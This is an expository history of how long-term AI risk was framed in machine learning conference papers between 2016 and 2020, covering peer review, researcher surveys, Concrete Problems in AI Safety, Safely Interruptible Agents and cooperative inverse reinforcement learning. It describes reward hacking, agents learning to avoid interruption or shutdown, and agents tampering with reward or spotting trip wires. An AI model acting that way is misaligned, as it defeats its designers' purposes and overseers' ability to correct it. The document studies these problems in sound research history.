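# How long-term AI risk was presented in machine learning conference papers, 2016–2020

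## Conference review, long-term risk, and the evidence available

Machine learning researchers publish their main results more often at annual conferences than in journals. Three of the most important are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, called NIPS until 2018), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Between 2016 and 2020, researchers worried about losing control of advanced AI began to publish at these conferences. They were concerned with long-term risk, meaning harm from AI much more capable than the systems of the time, including human extinction. Near-term harms, such as crashes, biased decisions or manipulative recommendations, come from systems already in use or about to be.

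Anyone who wrote such a paper had to explain why its problem mattered. A paper about a method for learning what a person wants could open with human extinction, with a household robot that misreads its owner, or with no harm at all. A paper's framing consists of the harm it mentions, the example it opens with and the works it cites for the concern. Anonymous reviewers strongly influenced which papers a conference accepted, so authors had reason to consider how a reviewer would react to the first page.

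### How a paper reached a conference

Conference review usually followed the course shown in the 2020 calendar in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines*. Authors uploaded a paper of up to eight pages by 5 June. Area chairs, the senior researchers who each oversee a batch of submissions, nominated some for rejection without review (a "desk rejection"). In July, reviewers wrote reviews of about four to six papers each. Neither they nor the area chairs could see the authors' names. Authors had a week in August to respond in a rebuttal. Reviewers and area chairs then discussed each paper, and authors learned the decision on 25 September.

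In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) limited the rebuttal to one page and barred authors from sending a revised paper with it. Accepted papers were allowed an extra page in the final version, and NeurIPS asked authors to consider making the improvements that reviewers had suggested. ICLR's *Author Guide* for 2020 let authors upload new versions before the decision, during a two-week discussion after the reviews appeared.

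A conference's proceedings are its accepted papers. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, usually with lighter review and often with no official proceedings. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly, usually on the arXiv server, without peer review. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) circulated as a preprint. NeurIPS treated preprints and workshops without proceedings as "non-archival", so authors could submit the same work to the main conference afterwards. A preprint may therefore preserve what an author wrote before any reviewer saw it.

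ICML's 2020 review form, which is online, gives a good idea of what reviewers had to judge. After summarising the paper's claims, a reviewer had to name at least one benefit "to the machine learning community" of presenting it. The reviewer then chose one of six verdicts, ranging from a paper worth fighting for to one whose results were wrong or already known, and justified the choice. The detailed comments were to cover novelty and significance, potential impact on the field of machine learning, support for the main claims, reproducibility, missing references and presentation.

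The review form had no question about whether the harm described in a paper's introduction was plausible. Reviewers could tick an optional box to mark a paper as socially relevant enough to accept despite some weaknesses in execution. Only the meta-reviewers, ICML's name for area chairs, saw the tick. A paper about preventing human extinction might have qualified, but no public record shows whether any reviewer used the box that way. On the required questions, reviewers could give credit for a long-term motivation only to the extent that they thought it made the work more significant for machine learning.

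NeurIPS used similar criteria. Under its guidelines, a contribution's significance depended on how much researchers or practitioners would use its ideas or be influenced by them. In 2020 the conference added a question on whether authors had adequately discussed their work's broader impact, but told them it would not reject a paper on that ground alone.

### Rewards and proxy rewards

Much of the technical work in this history uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step *t* the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward *r*ₜ, set by a rule called the reward function. Training searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected total *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

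Suppose designers want a robot to carry parcels across a garden. They give it 10 points for a delivery and take away 1 point for each move. The path around the flower bed takes five moves, and the shortcut through it takes three. With no discounting (γ = 1), the path scores 10 − 5 = 5 and the shortcut scores 10 − 3 = 7, so a well-trained robot tramples the flowers. The designers would have counted a ruined bed as a loss of 4 points, but they did not think to include it in the reward. By their real preferences, the shortcut is worth 10 − 3 − 4 = 3, less than the path.

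The function they wrote is a proxy reward, which only approximates what they want. A poor learner that never discovers the shortcut gets a proxy score and a real score of 5. A better learner finds the shortcut, which raises its proxy score to 7 but lowers its real score to 3. The result is worse because the learner is better at maximising the proxy, and this can happen without a malicious machine or a programming bug.

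### The concern in 2014 and 2015

The best-known statement of long-term AI risk is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a blog that covered the book in a series of posts, lays out the central argument as three theses. One is that the first superintelligent system could gain a decisive advantage over every rival and shape the future alone. Another is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not share human aims. The third, known as instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. If all three hold, a system with a decisive lead and the wrong goal would have the power and a reason to take what people depend on.

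A critic can dispute any of the three theses. For instance, if several systems of similar strength appeared together, none could act unchecked. The theses also involve no learning algorithm, dataset or experiment, so machine learning researchers could not tell from them what a conference paper on the subject would contain.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, described the concern in terms closer to the field's own. In an essay for the online magazine Edge, he noted that AI researchers work on maximising a utility or reward function and treat the function itself as given. But "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions", he wrote. His example was a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips and which starts converting all the matter it can reach into paper clips. He wrote that misaligned values in machines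 more capable than people could lead to "species-ending problems".

Russell proposed research on value alignment, the problem of making a system pursue what people actually want, as a remedy. One approach was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A robot that watches its owner make coffee learns how much the owner values coffee in those circumstances, without coming to want coffee for itself. Russell expected difficulties because people are inconsistent and weak-willed.

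Russell gave two reasons for this research. One was the long-term danger of extinction. The other, which he called "much more immediate", was that household robots and self-driving cars would need to share many human values. Both reasons lead to the same research problem, so an author could cite the robots and cars and omit extinction without changing the mathematics.

Others thought the worry was misdirected. In *The Myth Of AI* (Edge, 2014), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared the fear of an AI takeover to a religious belief. He imagined cheap home-printed drones that kill people, and argued that it makes no difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm directs them, because society has to deal with the drones in any case. Russell replied on the same site that the concern did not depend on machines becoming conscious or evil. An optimiser whose objective depends on only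 some of the variables it can affect will often push the others to extreme values, as the parcel robot does with the flowers. Lanier's point is sound when people can identify the dangerous device in advance, but it is weaker when a system finds its own means, which is the case Russell had in mind.

Private conversations among deep learning researchers are harder to document. David Krueger, who began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, co-supervised by Yoshua Bengio, describes the period in *Diary of a Doomer*. The account is a recollection, written about a decade later by a participant who argued for one side throughout. Krueger remembers telling labmates over drinks that superhuman AI would "eat the earth", and getting looks that suggested the remark was crazy. Most of the labmates seemed to have thought little about the subject. Krueger recalls that after *Superintelligence*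 appeared, Bengio blamed the alarm on people reading too much science fiction, and objected that whales have bigger brains than humans without being superintelligent. Bengio has since become a leading advocate for work on these risks.

Krueger also reproduces an email from the time, which is better evidence than memory. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, had issued an open letter with a document on research priorities, and Bengio had sent the lab an article critical of the letter. Krueger replied that the document "fails to convey a proper sense of urgency" and that this was "probably a deliberate move to gain wider support". The same email quotes a more alarming passage from further into the document, about systems that would rationally avoid being deactivated, so the long-term concern was not left out. Krueger was guessing at other people's motives,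 but at least one researcher in the field already suspected advocates of softening the message for a scientific audience.

### What surveys of conference authors found

Early polls reached few of the people who would later review these papers. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported on a questionnaire they had sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013. Toby Walsh pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that the sample was weak, because only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose participants were the most likely to respond.

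In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", 25% chose "never" and nobody chose the next ten years, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni published the result under a headline saying that most experts saw less of a threat than the public might think. But a distant date did not imply a lack of concern, since Stuart Russell, who was concerned about the risk, had also answered "more than 25 years".

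For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published papers at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences. In May and June 2016 they invited 1,634 researchers, without mentioning the survey's content in the invitation, and 352 replied (21%). Each respondent answered a random subset of the questions. When asked about the long-run effect of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, respondents gave a median probability of 5% to an "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome and 20% to an "extremely good" one.

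Some respondents also read an excerpt from Russell's reply on Edge and said whether it pointed to an important problem. Thirty-one percent called the problem moderately important, 34% called it important, and 5% ranked it among the most important in the field. Eleven percent thought it was not a real problem. When asked how valuable it was to work on this problem now, compared with other problems in the field, 63% answered "less valuable" or "much less valuable", and about 8% rated it above other work.

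Most respondents accepted that Russell had identified a real problem, and most also thought it could wait, so these two answers are inconsistent with general scorn. If reviewers held similar views, they were less likely to ridicule a paper on long-term risk than to ask why the problem needed work now, and a paper could readily answer with the example of a self-driving car or a household robot. This account of reviewing is inferred from opinions in a survey, since Grace and colleagues did not study how anyone reviewed papers.

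Support for safety research in general looked stronger. In the same survey, 48% said that society should prioritise it more than it did, and 12% said less. But the questionnaire defined such research as work aimed mainly at minimising the potential risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. Its examples included interpretability, formal verification and public policy as well as "long-term existential risks", so a respondent could want more safety research without wanting any on long-term risks.

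Three years later, a larger share of researchers wanted AI safety to be prioritized more. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contacted 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019 and heard from 524 (17%). Some had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and others had published there in 2015 and taken part in the earlier survey. When asked "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?", 68% answered more or much more.

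The questionnaire changed between 2016 and 2019. Zhang and colleagues defined AI safety as work that makes systems more robust, more trustworthy and more likely to do what their operator intends, which covers a lot of ordinary engineering. They warn that this new definition may explain the difference from 2016. In a separate question about which issues companies and governments should manage carefully over the next ten years, respondents ranked bias in criminal justice, the safety of autonomous vehicles, critical system failures, data privacy and mass surveillance highest. Researchers may have taken long-term risk more seriously in 2019 than in 2016, but the 68% figure is not enough to establish this.

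AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* is easier to compare with the 2016 survey than the 2019 one is. AI Impacts, a research group that had collaborated on the 2016 survey, kept almost all of the 2016 questions and again surveyed recent NeurIPS and ICML authors. It considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with either of the other surveys, because changes in wording had large effects on the answers.

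### What reviews and introductions can show

Reviews are more direct evidence than surveys of how the field received particular papers, but some conferences preserved them better than others. ICML's review form marked each answer as visible to authors, other reviewers or meta-reviewers, but never to the public.

*A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (2018) reports that NeurIPS had published anonymous reviews of all its accepted papers since 2013. *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?* (2021) confirms that only the accepted papers had public reviews. In its 2020 guidelines, NeurIPS told reviewers that reviews would become public after the decisions, but did not specify which papers this covered. Under its 2021 rules, the conference would release the reviews of accepted papers and keep rejected submissions private unless their authors chose otherwise.

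Synced's *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List* (2020) reports that NeurIPS accepted 1,903 of 9,467 full submissions that year, about one in five. If a reviewer rejected one of the others because its introduction mentioned superintelligence, the published record would not show it.

ICLR is the exception because it made official reviews public during the review process. OpenReview, the website that hosts them, also keeps the reviews, comments and submitted versions of papers that the conference did not accept. ICLR accepted 687 of 2,594 submissions for its 2020 conference, according to Synced (2019). Cases in which reviewers were openly hostile to a framing and the paper was rejected should therefore be easiest to find at ICLR.

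One rejection proves little about its cause. NeurIPS (2021) reports an experiment, run in 2014 and again in 2021, in which two committees independently judged the same papers. The second committee rejected 49.5% of the papers that the first had accepted in 2014, and 50.6% in 2021. A paper rejected after a reviewer's scornful remark about science fiction might therefore have been rejected anyway, or might have been accepted by other reviewers.

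Reviews that don't mention a paper's long-term motivation are even harder to interpret. The reviewer may have agreed with it, or may have skipped it to check the proofs. Reviewers with doubts could also have raised them privately, since ICML and NeurIPS both provided a box for confidential comments to the area chair. NeurIPS suggested using it for, among other things, "criticisms that are more bluntly stated".

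Published introductions may already reflect the reviewers' influence. NeurIPS authors submitted their final text after receiving reviews, so a modest opening paragraph might be the author's own choice or a concession to the reviewers. An earlier preprint, where one exists, can help to distinguish the two, as can successive versions on OpenReview. Neither can show what an author cut before posting anything because they expected a sceptical reader. A near-term example, such as self-driving cars, does not show that anything was cut, since some authors cared about that subject for its own sake.

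## 2016: Describing the risk as accidents in machine learning

### The 2015 research priorities

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) was the published version of the priorities document that Krueger found too mild in 2015, though the document did discuss losing control of AI. It divided the work into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term ones included unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. They also included four problems for computer scientists: proving that a system meets its specification, ensuring that the specification leads to acceptable behaviour, protecting the system from attackers, and keeping people able to correct it once it is running. The long-term priorities covered the same four problems for AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks.

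In discussing long-term control, Russell and colleagues described instrumental convergence, including the incentive to avoid deactivation, without using the term. They called for research on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist correction, and on superintelligence and rapid self-improvement. They did not claim that such AI was near, but compared the research to home insurance, which even a modest chance of fire justifies.

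More than 8,000 people signed the open letter based on this document. A signature is weak evidence of concern about long-term risk, because the document's research priorities also covered jobs, privacy and self-driving cars.

### Five kinds of accident

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) restated the concern in terms of accidents, which it defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from machine learning systems", without dividing it into short term and long term. The definition lists three causes: a wrong objective function (the quantity that training optimises, such as the reward), carelessness about the learning process, and other implementation errors. It excludes deliberate misuse but sets no limit on the size of the harm, so a broken vase and a global catastrophe could both be accidents. Six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI,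 Stanford and Berkeley wrote the paper, a preprint that conference papers later cited.

The running example is a robot that cleans an office. It causes a negative side effect if it knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean. Its designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would then have to think of every other thing the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues looked for a general penalty on changing the environment. The simplest version measures the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present and starting states. A robot with that penalty would also try to stop people from changing anything. Comparing the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already holding a heavy box.

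Reward hacking occurs when a system earns reward in a way that satisfies the reward formula but defeats its purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its vision, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans might make more messes to clean. Amodei and colleagues traced such failures to general causes, including Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target. An office robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain.

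Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system when the right objective is impractical to check often. The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask everyone in the office about every object. Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments in which an agent sees its reward in only 10% of episodes, while the experimenter scores it on all of them. To do well, the agent has to find signs of success that are easier to observe and learn when to trust them.

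The remaining problems are safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift. A robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A robot that learned its job on factory floors may use chemicals too harsh for an office. In general, a system trained on data from one distribution, *p*₀, may meet a different distribution, *p*\*, in use. The paper's goal is for the system to perform well on *p*\* often, and to recognise when it is performing badly.

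The technical sections come closer to describing long-term risk than the cleaning robot example does. Amodei and colleagues note in their discussion of reward hacking that an agent could tamper with whatever computes its reward. If a person is part of that process, the agent has an incentive to "coerce or harm them". They also propose trip wires, deliberate weaknesses that reveal when an agent is cheating, but warn that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise one and do less obvious harm elsewhere. These are the behaviours that worried Bostrom, but they appear well after the first page, among remarks on sensors and reward design.

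### Why the authors set superintelligence aside

The introduction cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* twice. The first citation comes at the end of a list of public concerns about AI, after privacy, security, fairness, economics and military uses. The second follows a statement that much public discussion of accidents had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent agents with the wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues thought that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could lead to needless speculation and imprecision, as some critics had complained. They also expected the basic problems in existing systems to matter more as AI became more capable.

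This argument is about how to do research and leaves open how likely the scenarios are. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concludes that the risk of larger accidents is "more difficult to gauge" and recommends an approach that will stay relevant as systems grow more powerful. It describes the work of the "Futurist Community", which includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies very advanced AI, as more philosophical than its own. The paper presents its own approach as likely to help with both short-term and long-term risks.

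Dario Amodei explained the choice two months later in a podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute (reproduced in full in Conn, 2016, *Transcript*). He had found the machine learning papers on these problems scattered and often tied to particular applications. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who came from outside the field, wrote about a distant future. Amodei wanted to work in the "middle space" between those papers and Bostrom and Yudkowsky's writing, on systems that people were building or would build within a few years. He did not dismiss the extreme scenarios, which he said the five problems could lead to in a system more powerful than humans. His difference with people who studied those scenarios was "more tactical", in that he wanted problems that experiments could test.

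The concern about near-term problems also looks genuine. Amodei described speech recognisers that failed on accented speech and Google photo software that had labelled people of colour as gorillas. Both are examples of distributional shift that don't involve an advanced agent.

The paper's supporters described it in different ways. Olah (2016) called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post on Google's research blog. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, told the Future of Life Institute's readers that the problems mattered for both near-term and long-term safety. Karnofsky (2016), in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended the paper to anyone wondering whether research could reduce the potential risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky wrote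 for the Open Philanthropy Project, which funded such research, and disclosed that four of the paper's authors were the organization's friends and technical advisors.

According to Amodei, Oren Etzioni, who had used his poll of AI researchers to play down the threat of superintelligence, told a journalist that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought sceptics like Etzioni had mostly objected to the vagueness of the long-term concern and welcomed problems a researcher could write a paper on. Amodei was describing the reception of his own work, but his explanation fits the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which most respondents accepted Russell's problem as real but few wanted to give it priority.

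### Agents that do not learn to resist interruption

Another paper from that summer, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, dealt directly with shutdown. It passed peer review, and Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong presented it at the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). Orseau worked at Google DeepMind, and Armstrong at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked.

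"Safely Interruptible Agents" uses as its main example a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which matters more. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying is then worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. This is unintended, and it happens because the robot treats the interruptions as part of its task.

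Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary takeover, during which the agent follows a separate policy, such as stopping. The agent's own policy is π, and the interruption policy is π′. *I*, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, and θ scales the chance that one takes effect. The agent acts according to the mixture θ*I*π′ + (1 − θ*I*)π. The agent is safely interruptible if θ can rise towards 1 over time while π still approaches the best policy for a world with no further interruptions.

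An agent can fail this test in a simple setting. Suppose it receives a reward of 0.9 per step in room A or 1 per step in room B. People can interrupt it only in room B, which sends it back to room A with no reward for that step. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, staying in room A is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, and moving to room B is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 without interruptions. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that takes them into account stays in room A, where nobody can interrupt it.

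Whether a learning algorithm falls into this trap depends on a detail of how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward they expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After receiving reward *r* and arriving in a new state *s*′, they move the old estimate towards these targets:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), taking the maximum over all actions *a*′
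- Sarsa: *r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next

If a person forces a poor action in state *s*′, Sarsa lowers its value estimate for the action that led there. Q-learning updates with the best available action in *s*′ instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions and that Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa by updating it with an action drawn from its own policy rather than the forced action.

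Orseau and Armstrong mention superintelligence in their introduction only after describing the warehouse robot and summarising their main results. They write that "some people" fear a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down, citing Bostrom and an earlier paper by Stephen Omohundro. Their counterexample is an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, and that people can still interrupt safely.

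The counterexample shows that even a very capable learner need not come to resist shutdown, but not that a real one would accept it. The idealised agent cannot be computed, and the guarantees hold only in the limit of endless learning. The proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes settings where damage is irreversible. The paper also assumes that the reward function is correct, and leaves open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can be made safe in the same way.

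A peer-reviewed paper could therefore mention long-term risk in 2016. But one paper at UAI is little evidence of what reviewers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR would have accepted, and it gave the subject one paragraph, in support of a theorem. Even MIRI's *New paper* (2016), an announcement for readers who already worried about superintelligence, described the work as research on "error-tolerant agent designs".

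### Workshops on reliable machine learning

Two workshops in 2016, both called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, brought near-term and long-term work together at the main conferences. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, organised the ICML workshop in June with five others, two of them from MIRI. Steinhardt's call for papers, *CfP* (2016), gives autonomous driving and automated surgical assistants as examples of high-stakes applications. It states the aim of making AI systems "robust and beneficial in the long run", but does not mention superintelligence.

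The NIPS workshop in December was supported by Open Philanthropy and two organisations interested in AI's long-term effects, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Steinhardt's call for the workshop listed five themes, including value learning, which covered how a system should act when it is uncertain what people value. NeurIPS's own abstract, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, lists only four themes and omits value learning. The organisers may have submitted the abstract before they settled the programme, and Anca Dragan's invited talk, *Learning Reliable Objectives* (2016), was on a closely related subject.

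Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, described two other events at the conference as focused on near-term safety, and wrote that this workshop "also covered long-term problems". In one of its papers, Armstrong and Jan Leike studied agents that learn a reward function while maximising it, which gives them an incentive to manipulate what they learn. In another, Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell examined the drawbacks of making a robot too compliant about its off switch. Zachary Lipton and colleagues wrote that existing algorithms forget past disasters and repeat them. To address this, they proposed a second model that estimates how soon a state is likely to lead to catastrophe.

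Safety research was easier to present at workshops than at the main conference. CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* reports 29 papers at the workshop and says such events are meant to "embed safety in the wider field". Krakovna listed only two main-conference papers relevant to long-term safety, one on safe exploration and the other on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal treatment of value alignment.

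### Whether "AI safety" was a deliberate widening

Looking back in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger writes that people adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 in "an effort to legitimize AI x-safety by broadening it". By "x-safety" he means work on preventing AI from destroying the world or causing human extinction. The broader term also covered the risk of self-driving cars crashing, and Krueger gives *Concrete Problems* as an example of the change. He had some inside knowledge, since Amodei and colleagues thank him for detailed feedback on the paper, but he presents the claim as a personal view.

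*Building Anthropic* is a later conversation among the AI company's founders, including Amodei and Chris Olah. In it, a speaker who helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls the paper "almost a kind of political project" from a time when many people did not take safety seriously. The goal was to collect problems that researchers would find reasonable, and to recruit credible authors from several institutions. The speaker remembers talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. He no longer thinks the paper chose quite the right problems, and values it more as "a consensus-building exercise".

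This is good evidence that the authors wanted legitimacy, but not that they hid a long-term motive. Amodei discussed that motive openly in 2016, and the paper acknowledges it by citing Bostrom.

Krueger's account of the word "safety" is less convincing, because engineers already used it in a wider sense and people worried about extinction were partly adopting an existing term. Russell and colleagues quote a 1994 paper in which Daniel Weld and Etzioni warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was "some credible means of making them safe". *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference* describes a meeting where speakers discussed the safety of automated vehicles and healthcare systems, and the general view was that human control over AI was not a serious long-term issue.

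Some papers kept the narrower meaning of "AI safety". *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defines it as a field concerned with the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, and calls *Concrete Problems* the field's landmark paper. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), by Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, traces the field to fears that AI could endanger humanity. Krueger writes that people popularised the term "existential safety" to counter the dilution of "AI safety". The newer term appears in the title of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020).

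### Accidents in deployed systems

Because Amodei and colleagues presented accidents as a practical problem, critics could compare the five listed problems with real accidents. The workshop paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) did this for three of them.

Two fatal crashes were used as examples of safe exploration. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. Uber expected its test cars to make mistakes and relied on a human operator to correct them, but the operator was looking at a phone. Managers could check on operators' behaviour but rarely did, and US investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla that crashed in Florida in 2016 was interruptible, since the driver could have overridden the Autopilot system, but the driver did not act in time. The investigators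 cited overreliance on automation.

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. The contest led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' private records. They argue that a company may knowingly accept harm to people with less power. Defining an accident as a departure from the designer's intentions excludes such harm.

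The example given for scalable oversight is IBM's Watson cancer adviser, on which a Houston cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. A new drug was then approved on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. This example fits the 2016 list quite well, since Amodei and colleagues had warned about substitutes that are easier to evaluate than the real objective.

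"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" partly answers Raji and Dobbe's criticism. The paper supports work on privacy and fairness, and treats accidents as a separate class of problem. It also states that technical remedies for side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful design. A defender could also argue that Raji and Dobbe's method is limited because it requires validating safety problems against real cases, and there are none for systems that do not exist yet.

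The Uber and Tesla crashes are also relevant to long-term risk. Orseau and Armstrong's theorems are about what an agent learns from interruptions, and they assume that someone is watching and will press the button. That assumption failed in both crashes, and the systems involved were far simpler than the ones Bostrom had in mind.

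## 2016–2017: Value alignment as learning an uncertain reward

*Concrete Problems* began its definition of an accident with a wrong objective. In 2016 and 2017, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote three papers about one remedy, a robot that is unsure of its reward function and treats what people do as evidence about it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, was the first author of all three. Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell co-wrote them, and Smitha Milli also co-wrote the third.

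The work began with concern about AI safety. Hadfield-Menell told Perry (2019), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, that an adviser returned from a sabbatical and suggested that they change their research direction entirely, to AI alignment and safety. In their first paper, they tried to define the problem formally.

### A game in which only the human knows the reward

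At NIPS 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL) as a definition of value alignment. They thought ordinary inverse reinforcement learning was close to what they needed but had two flaws. First, a robot that watches a person make coffee might come to want coffee for itself. Designers can prevent this by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising the person's reward. Second, and harder to fix, the method assumes that the person acts as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were watching. Someone who wants the robot to make the coffee tomorrow would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are.

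CIRL therefore makes the person a player. A game consists of:

- a set of states *S*, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ) for the chance of each next state, given the human's action *a*ᴴ and the robot's action *a*ᴿ
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, where the true one, θ, describes what the human wants
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ)
- a probability distribution *P*₀ over the starting state and θ
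- a discount factor γ

At the start, the state and θ are drawn from *P*₀. Both the human and the robot know *P*₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, they both act and observe each other's actions. Both receive the same reward, so the robot gains by learning what the human wants and the human gains by teaching it, without anyone having to program either behaviour.

Finding the best pair of strategies for two players with private information is usually intractable. Because θ is the only private information in CIRL, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could prove that the game reduces to a single-agent problem with |*S*| × |Θ| hidden states. The robot can play optimally by tracking the current state and its beliefs about θ. The reduced problem can still be very hard. The reduction also assumes that someone can program both the human and the robot to follow a joint plan, which the researchers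 call "clearly infeasible in reality".

### Why a person may do better to teach

In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, in any combination. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose that θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour concludes only that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00 in total, the robot infers that the human values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more.

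The same arithmetic shows when teaching the robot gives a better result. If the human makes two staples and the robot makes 90 more, the total is worth 92(1 − θ). If the human makes one of each item and the robot makes 50 of each, the total is worth 51 whatever θ is. Making one of each is therefore better when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, below 51/92 (about 0.55). A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption behind inverse reinforcement learning.

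Readers of Russell's essay on Edge might have recognised the paperclips, because the essay gives the example of a paperclip-making machine that consumes everything in reach. The conference paper does not mention the connection.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to collect reward on its own from a random starting point. The "expert" demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the "instructive" one visited both areas of high reward. The preprint (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives results for 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The instructive demonstration cut the reward that the robot lost through ignorance from 11.3 to 0.2 with three features in the reward function, and from 16.1 to 4.3 with ten.

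### The 2016 introduction and its reviews

The CIRL paper opens with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they need to be certain that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". It then gives the examples of King Midas and a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt and so keeps dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

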